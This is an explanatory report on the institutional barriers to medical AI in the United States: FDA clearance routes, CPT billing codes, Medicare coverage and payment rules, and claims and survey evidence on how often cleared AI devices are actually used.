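# Reimbursement, liability and manufacturing as brakes on deploying capable AI in medicine

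## From regulatory clearance to routine use

Medical artificial intelligence is software that analyses patient data, such as scans, heart tracings or conversations during appointments, and produces a finding, a risk estimate or a recommendation. In the United States, companies usually need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices, to sell such software for diagnosis or treatment. By September 2026 the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Hospitals and clinics use few of them routinely. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, blamed limited technology budgets, complicated revenue arrangements and a regulator that decides separately from the people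 who pay.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users. It can be slow for good reasons, such as a lack of evidence that the technology helps. Institutional friction is the part of the delay caused by rules, payment, law or organisation rather than by the limits of the technology. Medicine has plenty of friction and plenty of well-founded doubt about whether new tools help, which makes it a useful case for people forecasting AI's effects on the economy. Some of those forecasts concern takeoff speed, which is how fast AI moves from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it or, in another usage, how fast the economy changes as a result. Forecasters need to know how much of the gap between what medical AI can do and what clinics do with it comes from institutions, and how the answer should affect their forecasts.

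### What medical AI could do in late 2026

Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator simulates a panel of clinical experts working through a case step by step. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported that it was more than twice as accurate as generalist physicians on complex cases. It also chose tests with a lower estimated cost. The study passed peer review, but it tested the system on simulated patients under controlled conditions, according to *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026).

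General-purpose language models do well even when they aren't built into a medical product. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya et al., 2026) used 150 synthetic primary-care consultations in Polish, in which the doctor or model had to ask questions before making a diagnosis. The eight physicians put the right diagnosis first in 57% of cases, compared with 78.7% for Kimi K3, 74% for Claude Opus 5, 70.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physician reviewers rated 26.3% of the human treatment plans poor or very poor, compared with 5.3% of Claude's. The top score, 82%, went to Doctorina, which is made by the company that ran the study. The company had a reason to favour Doctorina but none to favour Claude or Kimi, so the general models' scores are probably more trustworthy than Doctorina's, although reviewers graded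 them in a separate round from the physicians.

There is less evidence from real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur and Li, 2026) describes a trial run of Google's AMIE, which took histories from patients before urgent-care appointments and presented possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their clinician. Safety supervisors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients did better because of AMIE.

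A randomised trial in Kenya enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 primary-care clinics. In half of the trial, a language model checked the clinician's notes during the visit and flagged concerns. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, a difference well within chance, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that independent clinicians who did not know which notes had AI support nevertheless judged the AI group's documentation and treatment planning significantly better. Treatment failures were so rare that even a cut of a quarter would have been hard to detect in a trial of that size, so the failure rates do not show a benefit and are only weak evidence against one.

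### The chain

A hypothetical program analyses an ordinary electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and flags patients whose hearts may be pumping weakly. Getting it from the company's first working version to routine use by doctors involves many people, most of whom never speak to one another.

| Step | Who decides | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Development | The company and its investors | Can we build it, and will anyone pay for it? |
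| FDA authorisation | The FDA | Is it safe and effective for its stated use, or at least as safe and effective as a device already on sale? |
| Billing code | A panel of the American Medical Association, which owns the CPT codes that US clinicians use to bill for services | Is this a distinct service, and do clinicians actually provide it? |
| Coverage | The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) and its contractors for Medicare, the public insurance for older people; private insurers for their own members | Do these patients need it? |
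| Payment rate | CMS for Medicare; private insurers in negotiation with hospitals | What does it cost to provide? |
| Hospital purchase | Executives, finance staff and senior clinicians | Does it earn or save enough, or improve care enough, to justify the bill? |
| Integration | The hospital's IT staff and the vendor of its electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts | Does it work with our data and our systems? |
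| Use | The individual clinician | Does it help with this patient, and who answers for a mistake? |

Some products skip steps. A hospital can buy an ambient scribe, which drafts the clinical note from the clinician's conversation with the patient, out of its technology budget without a billing code. For a few devices, payment can also come before authorisation. In January 2026, the FDA began taking statements of interest from manufacturers for TEMPO, a pilot for digital health devices used in ACCESS, a Medicare payment model. The agency may agree not to enforce certain requirements for a device in the pilot, including premarket authorisation, while the manufacturer collects and shares data on the device's performance.

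### Three routes through the FDA

Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Under the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the difference must raise no new kind of safety question, and the data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The data can come from bench tests and software validation as well as from patients.

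The De Novo route is for new kinds of device that have no predicate and pose low or moderate risk. The company must show that the device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. Under the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, a successful device can then serve as a predicate for later, similar devices. Premarket approval, the most stringent of the three routes, covers the highest-risk class, such as devices that sustain life. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* requires enough valid scientific evidence to assure the agency that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Strictly speaking, the FDA "clears" a 510(k) device and "approves" one that goes through premarket approval, but people often use "clearance" for all three.

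The 510(k) comparison is an awkward fit for AI. Bergman, Patel and Shah (2025), in *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*, point out that the predicates often contain no AI and were authorized by the FDA for a different task. They suggest that hospitals without the staff to evaluate a tool may then rely on the vendor or an enthusiastic colleague when deciding what to buy. The FDA's review routes also predate software that keeps changing after it is sold. The FDA acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device* that many changes to such software may need a new review.

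According to The Medical Futurist, the FDA had not authorised any device that runs on a language model by September 2026. That August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comment on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. So the kind of system that outscored Polish physicians in simulation had not yet passed the second step of the chain as a medical device. The FDA has been slow to settle its rules, but developers have also produced few trials in patients that it could use to judge their devices.

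### Clearance, validation and value

Regulatory clearance allows a company to sell a tool. Clinical validation tests whether the tool performs as intended in patients, and whether it is worth the money is a separate question. According to Jain and colleagues, the FDA examines whether a tool works, but not how much value it creates for its cost or how well it fits the way a clinic runs.

For the heart program, these findings could rest on very different evidence. It could get clearance by matching an older electrocardiogram program on stored recordings. To validate it, researchers would run it on new patients and check its flags against ultrasound scans of the heart. Better still, they would assign some clinics to use it and others not, then compare deaths and hospital stays.

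Suppose the accuracy study goes well. Of 1,000 patients, the program catches 27 of the 30 who have a weak heart, but it also flags 97 of the 970 who don't. The clinic then has to arrange 124 ultrasound scans to find 27 patients. Whether that is worth the money depends on the price of the scans and the software, how many of the 27 a doctor would have found anyway, and how much early treatment helps them. The company can get FDA clearance without knowing any of this.

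An insurer that asks for such figures is therefore not repeating the FDA's work. Jain and colleagues worry more about payment arrangements under which AI makes care more expensive without making it better than about good tools going unused. If they are right, some of the obstacles to routine use keep the health system from wasting money.

### Who pays, and who reviews the output

American medicine still relies heavily on fee-for-service, in which an insurer pays for each visit, test or procedure. Under capitation, the insurer pays the clinic or hospital a fixed sum for each patient over a set period, whatever care the patient needs. Many contracts, known as value-based payment, mix the two or add bonuses and penalties for quality.

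Whether the heart program is a good purchase can depend on how the hospital is paid. Under fee-for-service, a hospital without a billing code for the program takes on a new expense and gets no new income. With a code, it earns a fee for every use and more from follow-up scans, so it is tempted to run the program on everybody. If early treatment keeps patients out of hospital, it loses the income from their admissions. Under capitation, the hospital keeps the savings from avoided admissions, and the missing code hardly matters. But capitation and similar payment systems reward withholding care as well as preventing illness. Jain and colleagues cite algorithms in private Medicare plans that may override clinicians' judgment and deny older patients care after a hospital stay.

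A tool that brings in no fee has to compete for the technology budget. Jain and colleagues estimate that the US spends about $46 billion on health IT. Leading vendors of health records receive roughly a tenth of that, and the rest has to cover hardware, networks, cybersecurity, salaries and every other program the hospital runs. Changaris and Niameh (2026), in *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams*, find that the output of most AI tools matches no existing billing code, which makes the tools easier for well-resourced health systems to adopt than for rural clinics. They chose literature relevant to their argument and did not attempt a complete count, so "most" is an informed judgment.

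Payment also depends on who acts on the output. Assistive AI produces output that a clinician reviews before acting, as when the heart program flags a patient's chart and a cardiologist decides what to do. Autonomous AI issues a result or takes a clinical action without that review. A version of the heart program that directly sent the patient an instruction to book an ultrasound would be autonomous.

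Assistive tools are easier to fit into existing rules because a licensed person still makes the decision and bills for it. Changaris and Niameh recommend this arrangement, but it means the clinic pays for both the software and the clinician. The human review may also add little. Nkansah and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a language model working alone did well on diagnostic reasoning, but doctors with access to it did not score significantly better than doctors with conventional resources. Autonomous tools could save the clinician's time altogether, but someone would then have to decide what the payment is for and who is liable for an error.

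### How the steps multiply

Imagine a hundred products like the heart program, and merge the later stages of the chain into five hurdles: FDA authorisation, a billing code, coverage at a workable rate, purchase and integration by a hospital, and regular use by clinicians. Let 70% of the products that reach each hurdle get over it. The hundred become 70, then 49, 34, 24 and finally 17. In one line:

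0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

If 100 products faced five hurdles in turn and 70% passed each one, 17 would reach routine use. A 70% pass rate sounds lenient, and nobody at any single hurdle would feel responsible for the loss of the other 83. Reforming one hurdle would also achieve less than its supporters might expect. If every product got a billing code automatically, 24 would reach routine use. Raising all five pass rates to 90% would bring the number to 59.

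These percentages are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if each one is measured among the products that cleared the earlier hurdles. Multiplying rates measured across all hundred products would probably give too low an answer, because a product with a strong trial tends to do well with insurers, hospitals and doctors.

Waiting times add up instead of multiplying. If each hurdle takes a year and none can start before the previous one ends, the 17 tools that clear all five reach routine use after five years. A company that can clear two hurdles at once saves a year without improving its odds. A forecast of medical AI needs both the share of tools that reach routine use and the time they take, and a policy can easily change one without changing the other.

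It is harder to say why the other 83 failed. An insurer might refuse to cover the heart program out of caution, because no trial shows a benefit to patients, or because of friction, because the claim form has no code for the service. The two refusals look the same in a count of tools in use. Friction can also lead to the cautious refusal, since a company with no prospect of payment will struggle to raise the money for the trial that the cautious insurer wants to see.

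## How often cleared medical AI is used

Companies rarely disclose where their AI products are used after clearance, so researchers have mostly measured clinicians' use of them by counting bills. Since 2018, some CPT codes have described services that only AI software provides. Researchers can search insurance claims for those codes to count uses by date and place without relying on vendors' disclosures.

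### What the bills show

In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023, mostly from commercial health plans. They found 16 AI procedures with their own billing codes, only two of which had more than 10,000 claims. Assessment of coronary artery disease from a CT scan had 67,306, and automated screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, had 15,097. Analysis of coronary plaque had 4,459, and a liver MRI tool had 2,428. The other twelve each had fewer than 600, and two of them had none. Together, the 16 procedures accounted for about 91,500 claims, or one in every 120,000.

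Those figures are now dated, and they were collected when most of the codes were new. The median procedure had had a code for just over a year. Electrocardiogram software that checks for a weak heart, like the hypothetical program above, got its code in January 2023 and had 435 claims by June.

AI use was more common in zip codes that had an academic hospital, were metropolitan or had high incomes. Among zip codes with an academic hospital, 71% had at least one AI claim, compared with 9% of those without one. The figures were 14% and 3% for metropolitan and other zip codes, and 18% and 9% for those with median household incomes above and below $100,000. When Wu and colleagues included all three characteristics in one regression, the odds of an AI claim were about 17 times as high in zip codes with an academic hospital as in those without one, about 5 times as high in metropolitan zip codes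 as in others, and about 1.5 times as high in high-income zip codes as in lower-income ones.

A single claim was enough to make a zip code an adopter, though, and places with big hospitals submit more claims of every kind. Of the zip codes with AI claims, 89% were metropolitan, but so were 87% of the zip codes in a random sample of all claims, so the urban tilt mostly reflects where Americans receive care. General billing patterns explain less of the income tilt, since 32% of the AI zip codes were high-income compared with 17% in the random sample. Bergman and colleagues found a similar pattern in manufacturers' payments. Hospitals with at least 400 beds were 76% more likely than those with under 100 to have an affiliated clinician who had been paid by a maker of AI devices. Nearly all the clinicians who took such payments received food and drink. The payments could be a cause of higher use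 or a result of it.

Commercial plans mostly cover people under 65. For older patients, Joshua Liao of the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center and colleagues counted the AI services that radiologists billed to traditional Medicare between 2018 and 2023. Morton reports in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* that radiologists billed Medicare for 83,392 services. Medicare paid $8 million for 47.4% of them and denied the rest, which would have cost another $16.4 million.

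One test, CT-derived fractional flow reserve, made up 90.7% of the paid services. This coronary test, which also led the commercial claims, uses software to build a three-dimensional model of the heart's arteries from a CT scan and calculate how well blood flows through them. All the other AI services combined were paid for 3,690 times in six years.

Press accounts of the denials disagree. Radiology Business' *AI-generated reports cut read times* (2025) reports 53,857 denials, which is 10,000 too many for the 53% share it gives alongside. Morton's article gives 52.6% as the denial share for 2023, but that figure covers all six years, and the article's own counts for 2023 give 68.2%. The "one-third" in its headline matches the dollars for all six years, or the services for 2023, but not the services for all six years. In the table, the row for 2019 to 2022 is the total minus the other years.

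| Period | Services submitted | Paid | Denied | Share denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,507 | 424 | 1,083 | 71.9% |
| 2019–2022 | 28,299 | 22,097 | 6,202 | 21.9% |
| 2023 | 53,586 | 17,014 | 36,572 | 68.2% |
| All six years | 83,392 | 39,535 | 43,857 | 52.6% |

Medicare paid for almost four in five of these services in the middle years. In 2023 it denied nearly six times as many as in the previous four years combined, though the number it paid for also rose. The claims don't record why Medicare refused, so the surge could reflect a payment rule, careless billing or patients who didn't qualify for the test. Radiologists had already provided the service when Medicare denied a claim, so 83,392 is the better measure of use. The denials are relevant to whether radiologists will keep providing the service.

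A newer study of commercially insured adults reached a similar result. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found 14,133 paid uses of AI software in the MarketScan claims database between 2018 and 2023. Annual use rose from 335 to 6,939, and the coronary test accounted for three-quarters of the total. These uses involved 8,272 of almost 16 million patients, about one in 1,900.

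Most of the 16 million had no reason to have a coronary CT scan, so that ratio makes the software look less used than it was. The right denominator is the number of patients the software could have helped, which none of these claims studies provides. Zhang and colleagues' inference about insurance also lacks a denominator. Only 12% of the AI patients belonged to health maintenance organisations, which tend to control referrals tightly, compared with 44% in preferred provider plans, which are looser. Without knowing how many of the 16 million belonged to each type of plan, nobody can tell whether the tighter plans reduced use.

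Growth in claims can also have a local cause. *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, an analysis by the law and consulting firm Manatt, includes the private Medicare Advantage plans that Liao and colleagues left out. In its data, the number of Medicare patients receiving AI-enabled care rose from 2,582 in 2018 to 104,769 in 2023. Almost 40,000 of the 2023 patients had the electrocardiogram test, which was in the first year of its code, and Manatt suspects that a clinical trial at the Mayo Clinic caused the surge. Minnesota, Mayo's home state, had nearly 13,000 recipients per million beneficiaries, while Vermont had 136. Even without the electrocardiogram patients, the total would have grown about 25-fold. But one research project may account for more than a third of the patients in 2023, and their use of the test is weak evidence of what doctors elsewhere would choose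 to do.

### What claims miss

Much medical AI is never billed separately. Hospitals buy some tools from their own budgets, often as part of a larger subscription. Wu and colleagues cite a report that Epic, the leading vendor of electronic health records, had about 20 predictive algorithms. Other AI is built into hardware, such as the software in some GE X-ray systems. Clinics also try tools in unpaid pilots.

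A search for AI billing codes misses some of the AI that gets billed. A clinic that uses a modern neural network to check a mammogram bills the same code as one using detection software from the 1990s, so Wu and colleagues had to leave mammography out. Medicare has made add-on payments to hospitals for some AI used on inpatients, such as software that looks for strokes, and these don't show up under the AI codes either. Providers commonly bill radiology tools under older codes that don't mention AI. The claims are therefore least informative about radiology, which accounts for more than three-quarters of cleared devices.

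Hospital surveys capture much of the AI use that bills leave out, and they find far more use. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) describes a survey from 2022. ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy, reported on AI within the record system that predicts patients' risks or other outcomes. Friebel, Arnold and colleagues (2026), in *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals*, used a stricter definition, counting only hospitals that had fully integrated AI into some area of their work. The newest figures are in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals.

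| Year of survey | What counted as use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI imaging tools for clinical purposes | 44% | The Pew Charitable Trusts |
| 2024 | Predictive AI in the electronic record | 71% | ASTP |
| 2024 | Full integration of AI in at least one clinical or operational area | 33% | Friebel and colleagues |
| 2025 | Any predictive or generative AI | 81% | Richwine and colleagues |
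| 2025 | AI that helps to interpret medical images | 55% | Richwine and colleagues |

The two figures for 2024 differ more than twofold, largely because they define adoption differently. Friebel and colleagues counted hospitals that were still testing or expanding their AI as non-adopters, so 33% is a lower bound. The 81% for 2025 is closer to an upper bound because it includes ambient scribes, which 73% of hospitals used and which are not the kind of diagnostic device the FDA clears.

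The 55% for image interpretation is the best comparison with the claims, and both can be right because a hospital that runs one program on a few chest scans a week counts as a user in the survey, just like a hospital that runs AI on every scan. In the 2022 survey, 82% of the hospitals with FDA-cleared imaging tools had only one or two of them. Hospitals have presumably added more since. These surveys show that most American hospitals use AI, but they don't measure how many patients it reaches.

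### Low use as sound judgement

Hospitals may not be using cleared devices because nobody has shown that they help patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial. For 28 of those 34, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health. Three devices had trials whose main measure was an outcome patients would care about, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices and three registered trials.

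The figure of three is probably too low. The researchers found trials by following registry links in the FDA's public summaries of its decisions, so they could miss a trial that began after clearance or one that a university ran without the manufacturer. The FDA warns that these summaries leave out most of what an application may contain. The researchers also searched the medical literature for outcome studies, but the search was automated and relied on device and manufacturer names.

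Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, searched by hand for peer-reviewed research on 691 devices cleared by July 2023 and found it for 272. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who traced papers from trial registrations, reported publications for 12 devices out of nearly twice as many. Most of the difference arises because Lin and colleagues accepted any paper that analysed a device's performance. Both teams found little evidence on patient outcomes. In the summaries that Lin and colleagues read, six devices had data from a randomised trial and three had data on patient outcomes.

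Some of the 691 devices on the FDA's list don't need an outcome trial. They include a family of Siemens PET/CT scanners with AI features, and testing whether each feature lowers the death rate would make little sense. Hospitals use these features whenever they run the scanner, without billing for them or making a separate decision to adopt them. The criticism that trials are missing applies most strongly to software that tells a doctor something new about a patient. A hospital considering such software may find published accuracy figures, but it will rarely find public proof of benefit.

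Mammography shows why accuracy figures may not be enough to justify buying medical AI. Early studies of computer-aided detection suggested it could raise detection rates by up to 20%. The FDA approved several products in the early 2000s, but later research found no tangible benefit to women, as Wu and colleagues recount. A clinic would have been right not to buy the software, though it would have seemed behind the times.

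Weak evidence can't be the only thing holding back medical AI, because hospitals readily adopt poorly tested AI when it is easy to get. Abulibdeh and colleagues point to Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of US hospitals deployed it. An outside evaluation found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. The hospitals that deployed it already had Epic's record system and didn't need a billing code to switch the model on. If caution about evidence were the main barrier, this model should have been one of the slowest to spread.

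The shortage of trials also has causes outside the technology. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that a trial takes money and time for little immediate return, that investors reward clearance more than proof of benefit, and that the software may be out of date before the results arrive. They also say that payers cover cleared devices whether or not there is outcome evidence, so companies have no reason to collect it. The Medicare figures don't fit that last point well, because a company whose product radiologists bill for can expect many denials. It is unknown whether better evidence would have got those claims paid.

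Friebel and colleagues analysed survey data in which about 77% of non-profit hospitals cited cost and resources as a challenge in adopting AI, and 71% cited regulatory compliance and safety concerns. Because the survey combined compliance and safety in a single item, a hospital that feared a tool would hurt patients gave the same answer as one that couldn't manage the paperwork.

### A test for friction

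Each case of non-use has to be judged separately. It counts as friction when there is good evidence that the tool improves outcomes, somebody wanted to use it, and an identifiable rule stopped them. If any of these conditions is missing, another explanation is at least as likely.

Good evidence for the heart program would be a favourable result from a trial comparing clinics with and without it. The standard should match the product's purpose. For software meant only to save radiologists time, the evidence needs to show that it does so without more missed diagnoses.

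Requiring a willing user excludes products that failed for ordinary commercial reasons. Wu and colleagues found no claims for software that analyses faces for signs of genetic disease, or for software that estimates bone density from X-rays. Both billing codes were new, and perhaps doctors were waiting for insurers to set a price, but the lack of claims doesn't show that they wanted the products. A clinician who bills for a service and is refused payment has shown willingness, as has a hospital that signs a contract and then cancels it because the insurer won't pay.

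It should be possible to name the document that contains the rule, such as a coverage policy, a licensing law, or a billing code with no payment attached. A high price is not a rule. If a hospital concludes that the heart program costs more than it is worth, that is a purchasing decision, and possibly a good one. A sensible rule can still cause friction for a product that works. For example, an insurer's demand for two large trials may delay that product while keeping out many useless ones.

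The 43,857 services that Medicare denied to radiologists meet only part of this test. The radiologists were clearly willing to provide them, but the rule behind each denial is unknown and the strength of the evidence varies by service, so the total can't be treated as a count of good care that was blocked. The strongest cases will be those where a rule changes and little else does. If an insurer starts paying for a tool in January and use has tripled by summer, with no new trial in between, the old payment rule was probably the obstacle. Flat use would suggest a different obstacle.

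The test will miss some real friction, such as a useful product whose maker never ran a trial because it saw no prospect of payment, so the cases that pass give a minimum for the delay that institutions cause. Counting every untested product as a loss would be worse, because many would have turned out like the early mammography software. The gap between the 1,357 cleared devices and the handful that appear often in claims can't serve as a maximum, because it includes scanner features in daily use, devices whose codes are only a few months old, and products that nobody wanted.

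## How Medicare codes, covers and pays for AI software

Even after FDA clearance, the heart program needs a billing code, coverage and a payment rate before Medicare will pay a clinic for using it. Companies follow this process closely because Medicare payment often determines whether clinical software succeeds, according to a July 2026 alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati. Private insurers use the same codes and often take Medicare's rates as a starting point for their own.

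### Getting a code

The American Medical Association's CPT Editorial Panel meets three times a year to decide on new codes. A company with a new kind of service usually applies for a Category III code first. It has to show that clinicians have already performed the service on people and provide further support, such as published research, a trial in progress or the backing of an adviser from a specialty that would use it. The service doesn't need FDA clearance at this stage. The panel releases new Category III codes every January and July, and clinicians can bill them six months later, so a company waits about a year between applying and the first claim.

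The code expires after five years unless the panel extends it or converts it to Category I. Before converting it, the panel wants FDA clearance where the law requires it and published evidence that the service works. It also wants many clinicians across the country to be performing the service, about as often as its intended use would suggest. Such widespread use is hard to achieve without dependable payment. If the maker of the heart program spends two years persuading hospitals to try it, it has three years left to run a trial, publish the results and build up national use. Still, the panel has a reason to ask for widespread use, since Wu and colleagues found two AI procedures that had codes but no claims.

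Medicare can pay for a service that has a Category III code. In doctors' offices, the regional contractors that process Medicare's claims set the price. In hospital outpatient departments, CMS can set a national rate for the code. Private insurers are often less willing to pay because they take a temporary code as a sign that the service is experimental.

The 2027 CPT code set includes 299 new codes, ten of them for AI (Twenter, 2026, *AMA releases CPT 2027 code set with 299 new codes*). Rival products can share a code and many devices don't need one, so the ten new codes can't be compared directly with the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list.

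### Valuing work that nobody does

Medicare pays doctors under the Physician Fee Schedule, which assigns each service relative value units. These units cover the physician's work, the practice's expenses (staff, supplies and equipment) and liability insurance. A committee convened by the American Medical Association recommends values, and CMS sets them. CMS adjusts the units for local costs and multiplies them by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. For most clinicians, this factor falls from $33.40 in 2026 to $32.63 in 2027, according to Kent's *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*.

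Suppose a cardiologist's reading of a heart test is worth 1.5 units: 1 for work, 0.45 for practice expense and 0.05 for insurance. Leaving out the local adjustment, Medicare pays:

1.5 × $32.63 = $48.95

If an autonomous version of the heart program does the reading, the unit for work disappears and half a unit remains:

0.5 × $32.63 = $16.32

Medicare can reasonably pay less when a service takes less labour, but the $16.32 payment is unrelated to the cost of the software. It is generous if the clinic pays the vendor $2 per use and far too low if the clinic pays $40. As WSGR notes, CMS acknowledged in its 2026 proposals that its payment systems were not designed for technologies whose value comes from scalable algorithms instead of material inputs.

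CMS has tried to fit software into practice expense, where it counts equipment by the minute. It has long assumed that an ordinary machine is available for 150,000 minutes a year and in use for half of them. A $100,000 machine that lasts five years therefore costs about 27 cents a minute before interest and maintenance. Using it for half an hour adds $8 to the cost of a service, while running a $100,000 program for one minute adds only 27 cents. Most of the program's cost came from collecting data and training and testing the model, which don't depend on how long the program takes to run.

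Many vendors charge for each use instead, but CMS has historically refused to count such fees as a direct cost. The AMA's committee recommended counting a $25 analysis fee when valuing CPT 92229, the code for software that reads retinal photographs without a doctor. In its rule for 2021, CMS declined and left the price to the regional contractors. A year later it set national values by copying those of CPT 92325, a code for modifying a contact lens. According to WSGR, the practice-expense method still relies largely on surveys of doctors' costs from the late 2000s, before services like this existed.

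Refusing the vendor's per-use fee is defensible. A company that sells a scanner has to compete on a price that many buyers can see, whereas the only vendor of a new algorithm can charge whatever it likes. If Medicare reimbursed the fee in full, the vendor could raise it without losing customers. But the contact-lens comparison was no better than the fee as a guide to what reading a retinal photograph is worth.

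### Coverage, region by region

By law, Medicare covers only services that are "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating an illness or injury, with a list of exceptions. CMS can decide whether to cover a service nationwide by issuing a national coverage determination, which takes about nine months from a formal request, or longer if the agency wants an outside review. A regional contractor can issue a local coverage determination for its own area. Many services have neither, so the contractor decides claim by claim.

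These policies often list the diagnoses that justify a service, so contractors in two regions can make different coverage decisions for the same patient. A national decision would remove these differences, but seeking one is risky for a company with limited evidence, because a refusal would apply everywhere. Such a company may do better to seek coverage from one contractor at a time while its trial runs.

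Medicare also excludes most tests that look for disease in people without symptoms, unless the law makes an exception, as it does for mammograms. A hospital can set AI software to run on every electrocardiogram it records, but Medicare might cover the heart program for a patient who is short of breath and refuse it for one having a routine check. A hospital that bills for every patient can therefore expect many denials, even if every result is accurate. Some of the radiologists' claims may have been denied for this reason.

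### Separate payment or one price for everything

Medicare pays hospital outpatient departments under a different system. CMS sorts their services into Ambulatory Payment Classifications, which are groups of services that share a payment rate. Each code has a status indicator that shows whether the contractor should pay for the service separately or treat it as part of another one.

If CMS includes the heart program in its payment for an electrocardiogram, a hospital receives the same amount with or without the software. The software's cost eventually raises the electrocardiogram rate, because CMS updates its rates from hospitals' reported costs. But every hospital receives the increase, including those that never bought the program, so the increase gives hospitals little incentive to buy it.

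Even when Medicare pays for AI software separately, the rate can over time fall below what hospitals pay the vendor. CMS estimates what a service costs by multiplying the hospital's list price by the department's usual ratio of costs to list prices. If a hospital buys an analysis for $900 and lists it at $3,000, and costs in its imaging department average 20% of list prices, CMS records a cost of $600. The hospital would have to list the analysis at $4,500 for CMS to arrive at the true cost, and many finance departments don't price software with this calculation in mind.

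CMS places services with too little cost data in new-technology groups. Each group covers a range of costs, and CMS pays the hospital the midpoint, so a service in the $901 to $1,000 group earns the hospital $950.50. Vendors like these groups because they know the rate in advance. CMS intends to keep a service in one only until there are enough claims to place it elsewhere.

### How denials use up the margin

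Suppose a vendor charges a hospital $900 per analysis and Medicare's rate is $950. If Medicare denies a share *d* of the claims and the hospital still owes the vendor for all of them, the hospital's average result per case is:

$950 × (1 − *d*) − $900

The hospital breaks even when *d* is 50/950, or 5.3%. Per case, it makes $2.50 if one in 20 claims is denied and loses $45 if one in ten is. The table adds the denial rates from the radiologists' Medicare claims.

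| Share of claims denied | Source of the rate | Average payment | Hospital's result per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Hypothetical | $950 | +$50 |
| 5.3% | Break-even point | $900 | $0 |
| 21.9% | Radiologists' claims, 2019–2022 | $742 | −$158 |
| 52.6% | Radiologists' claims, 2018–2023 | $450 | −$450 |
| 68.2% | Radiologists' claims, 2023 | $302 | −$598 |

A hospital that orders 500 analyses a year loses about $225,000 at a denial rate of 52.6%. It would break even only if the vendor halved its price. The hospital would have lost money on these terms even in the years when Medicare paid almost four in five claims.

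A real hospital could do better than this by winning some appeals, running the software only on patients who meet the coverage policy, or negotiating a contract under which it doesn't pay the vendor for denied claims. It might also accept the loss if the analysis brings in patients for well-paid procedures. The denial rates come from radiologists' claims for several different services, so they aren't a forecast for any one product in a hospital.

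A hospital can lose money even on a claim that Medicare approves. The $950 includes the patient's share, usually 20%, or $190. If the hospital can't collect that from the patient or a supplementary insurer, it receives $760 and loses $140. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the staff who send the scans and chase the claims. Although the rate is $50 above the vendor's price, a finance director who expects even a modest number of denials would turn the product down.

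### Add-on payments for hospital inpatients

Medicare pays a hospital one amount for a patient's whole stay, based mainly on the diagnosis and the treatment, and the hospital pays for any software out of that sum. The exception is the new-technology add-on payment, which lasts for two or three years. If a stay that involves the new technology costs more than the standard payment, Medicare usually covers up to 65% of the technology's cost. The manufacturer normally has to show that its product is new, that the standard payment is inadequate, and that the product is a substantial clinical improvement on what hospitals already have.

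Some devices could skip most of this through an alternative pathway. The Healthcare Financial Management Association's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) explains that the pathway used a special FDA programme as a proxy for newness and clinical improvement, so the manufacturer had to demonstrate only that its device was costly. CMS (2026) abolished the pathway in its final inpatient rule for fiscal 2027, issued on July 31, 2026.

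Manufacturers lose a quick route to payment when the alternative pathway is abolished, but the FDA's "breakthrough" status was a weak proxy for benefit to patients. The FDA can grant that status while a device is still in development if it reasonably expects the device to help patients, so the pathway allowed Medicare to pay extra for a device with no proof of better outcomes. Abolishing the pathway will delay payment for some tools that work, but it also gives companies a reason to run the trials that most AI devices lack. A refusal under the new rule would count as friction only if the company already had good evidence of benefit.

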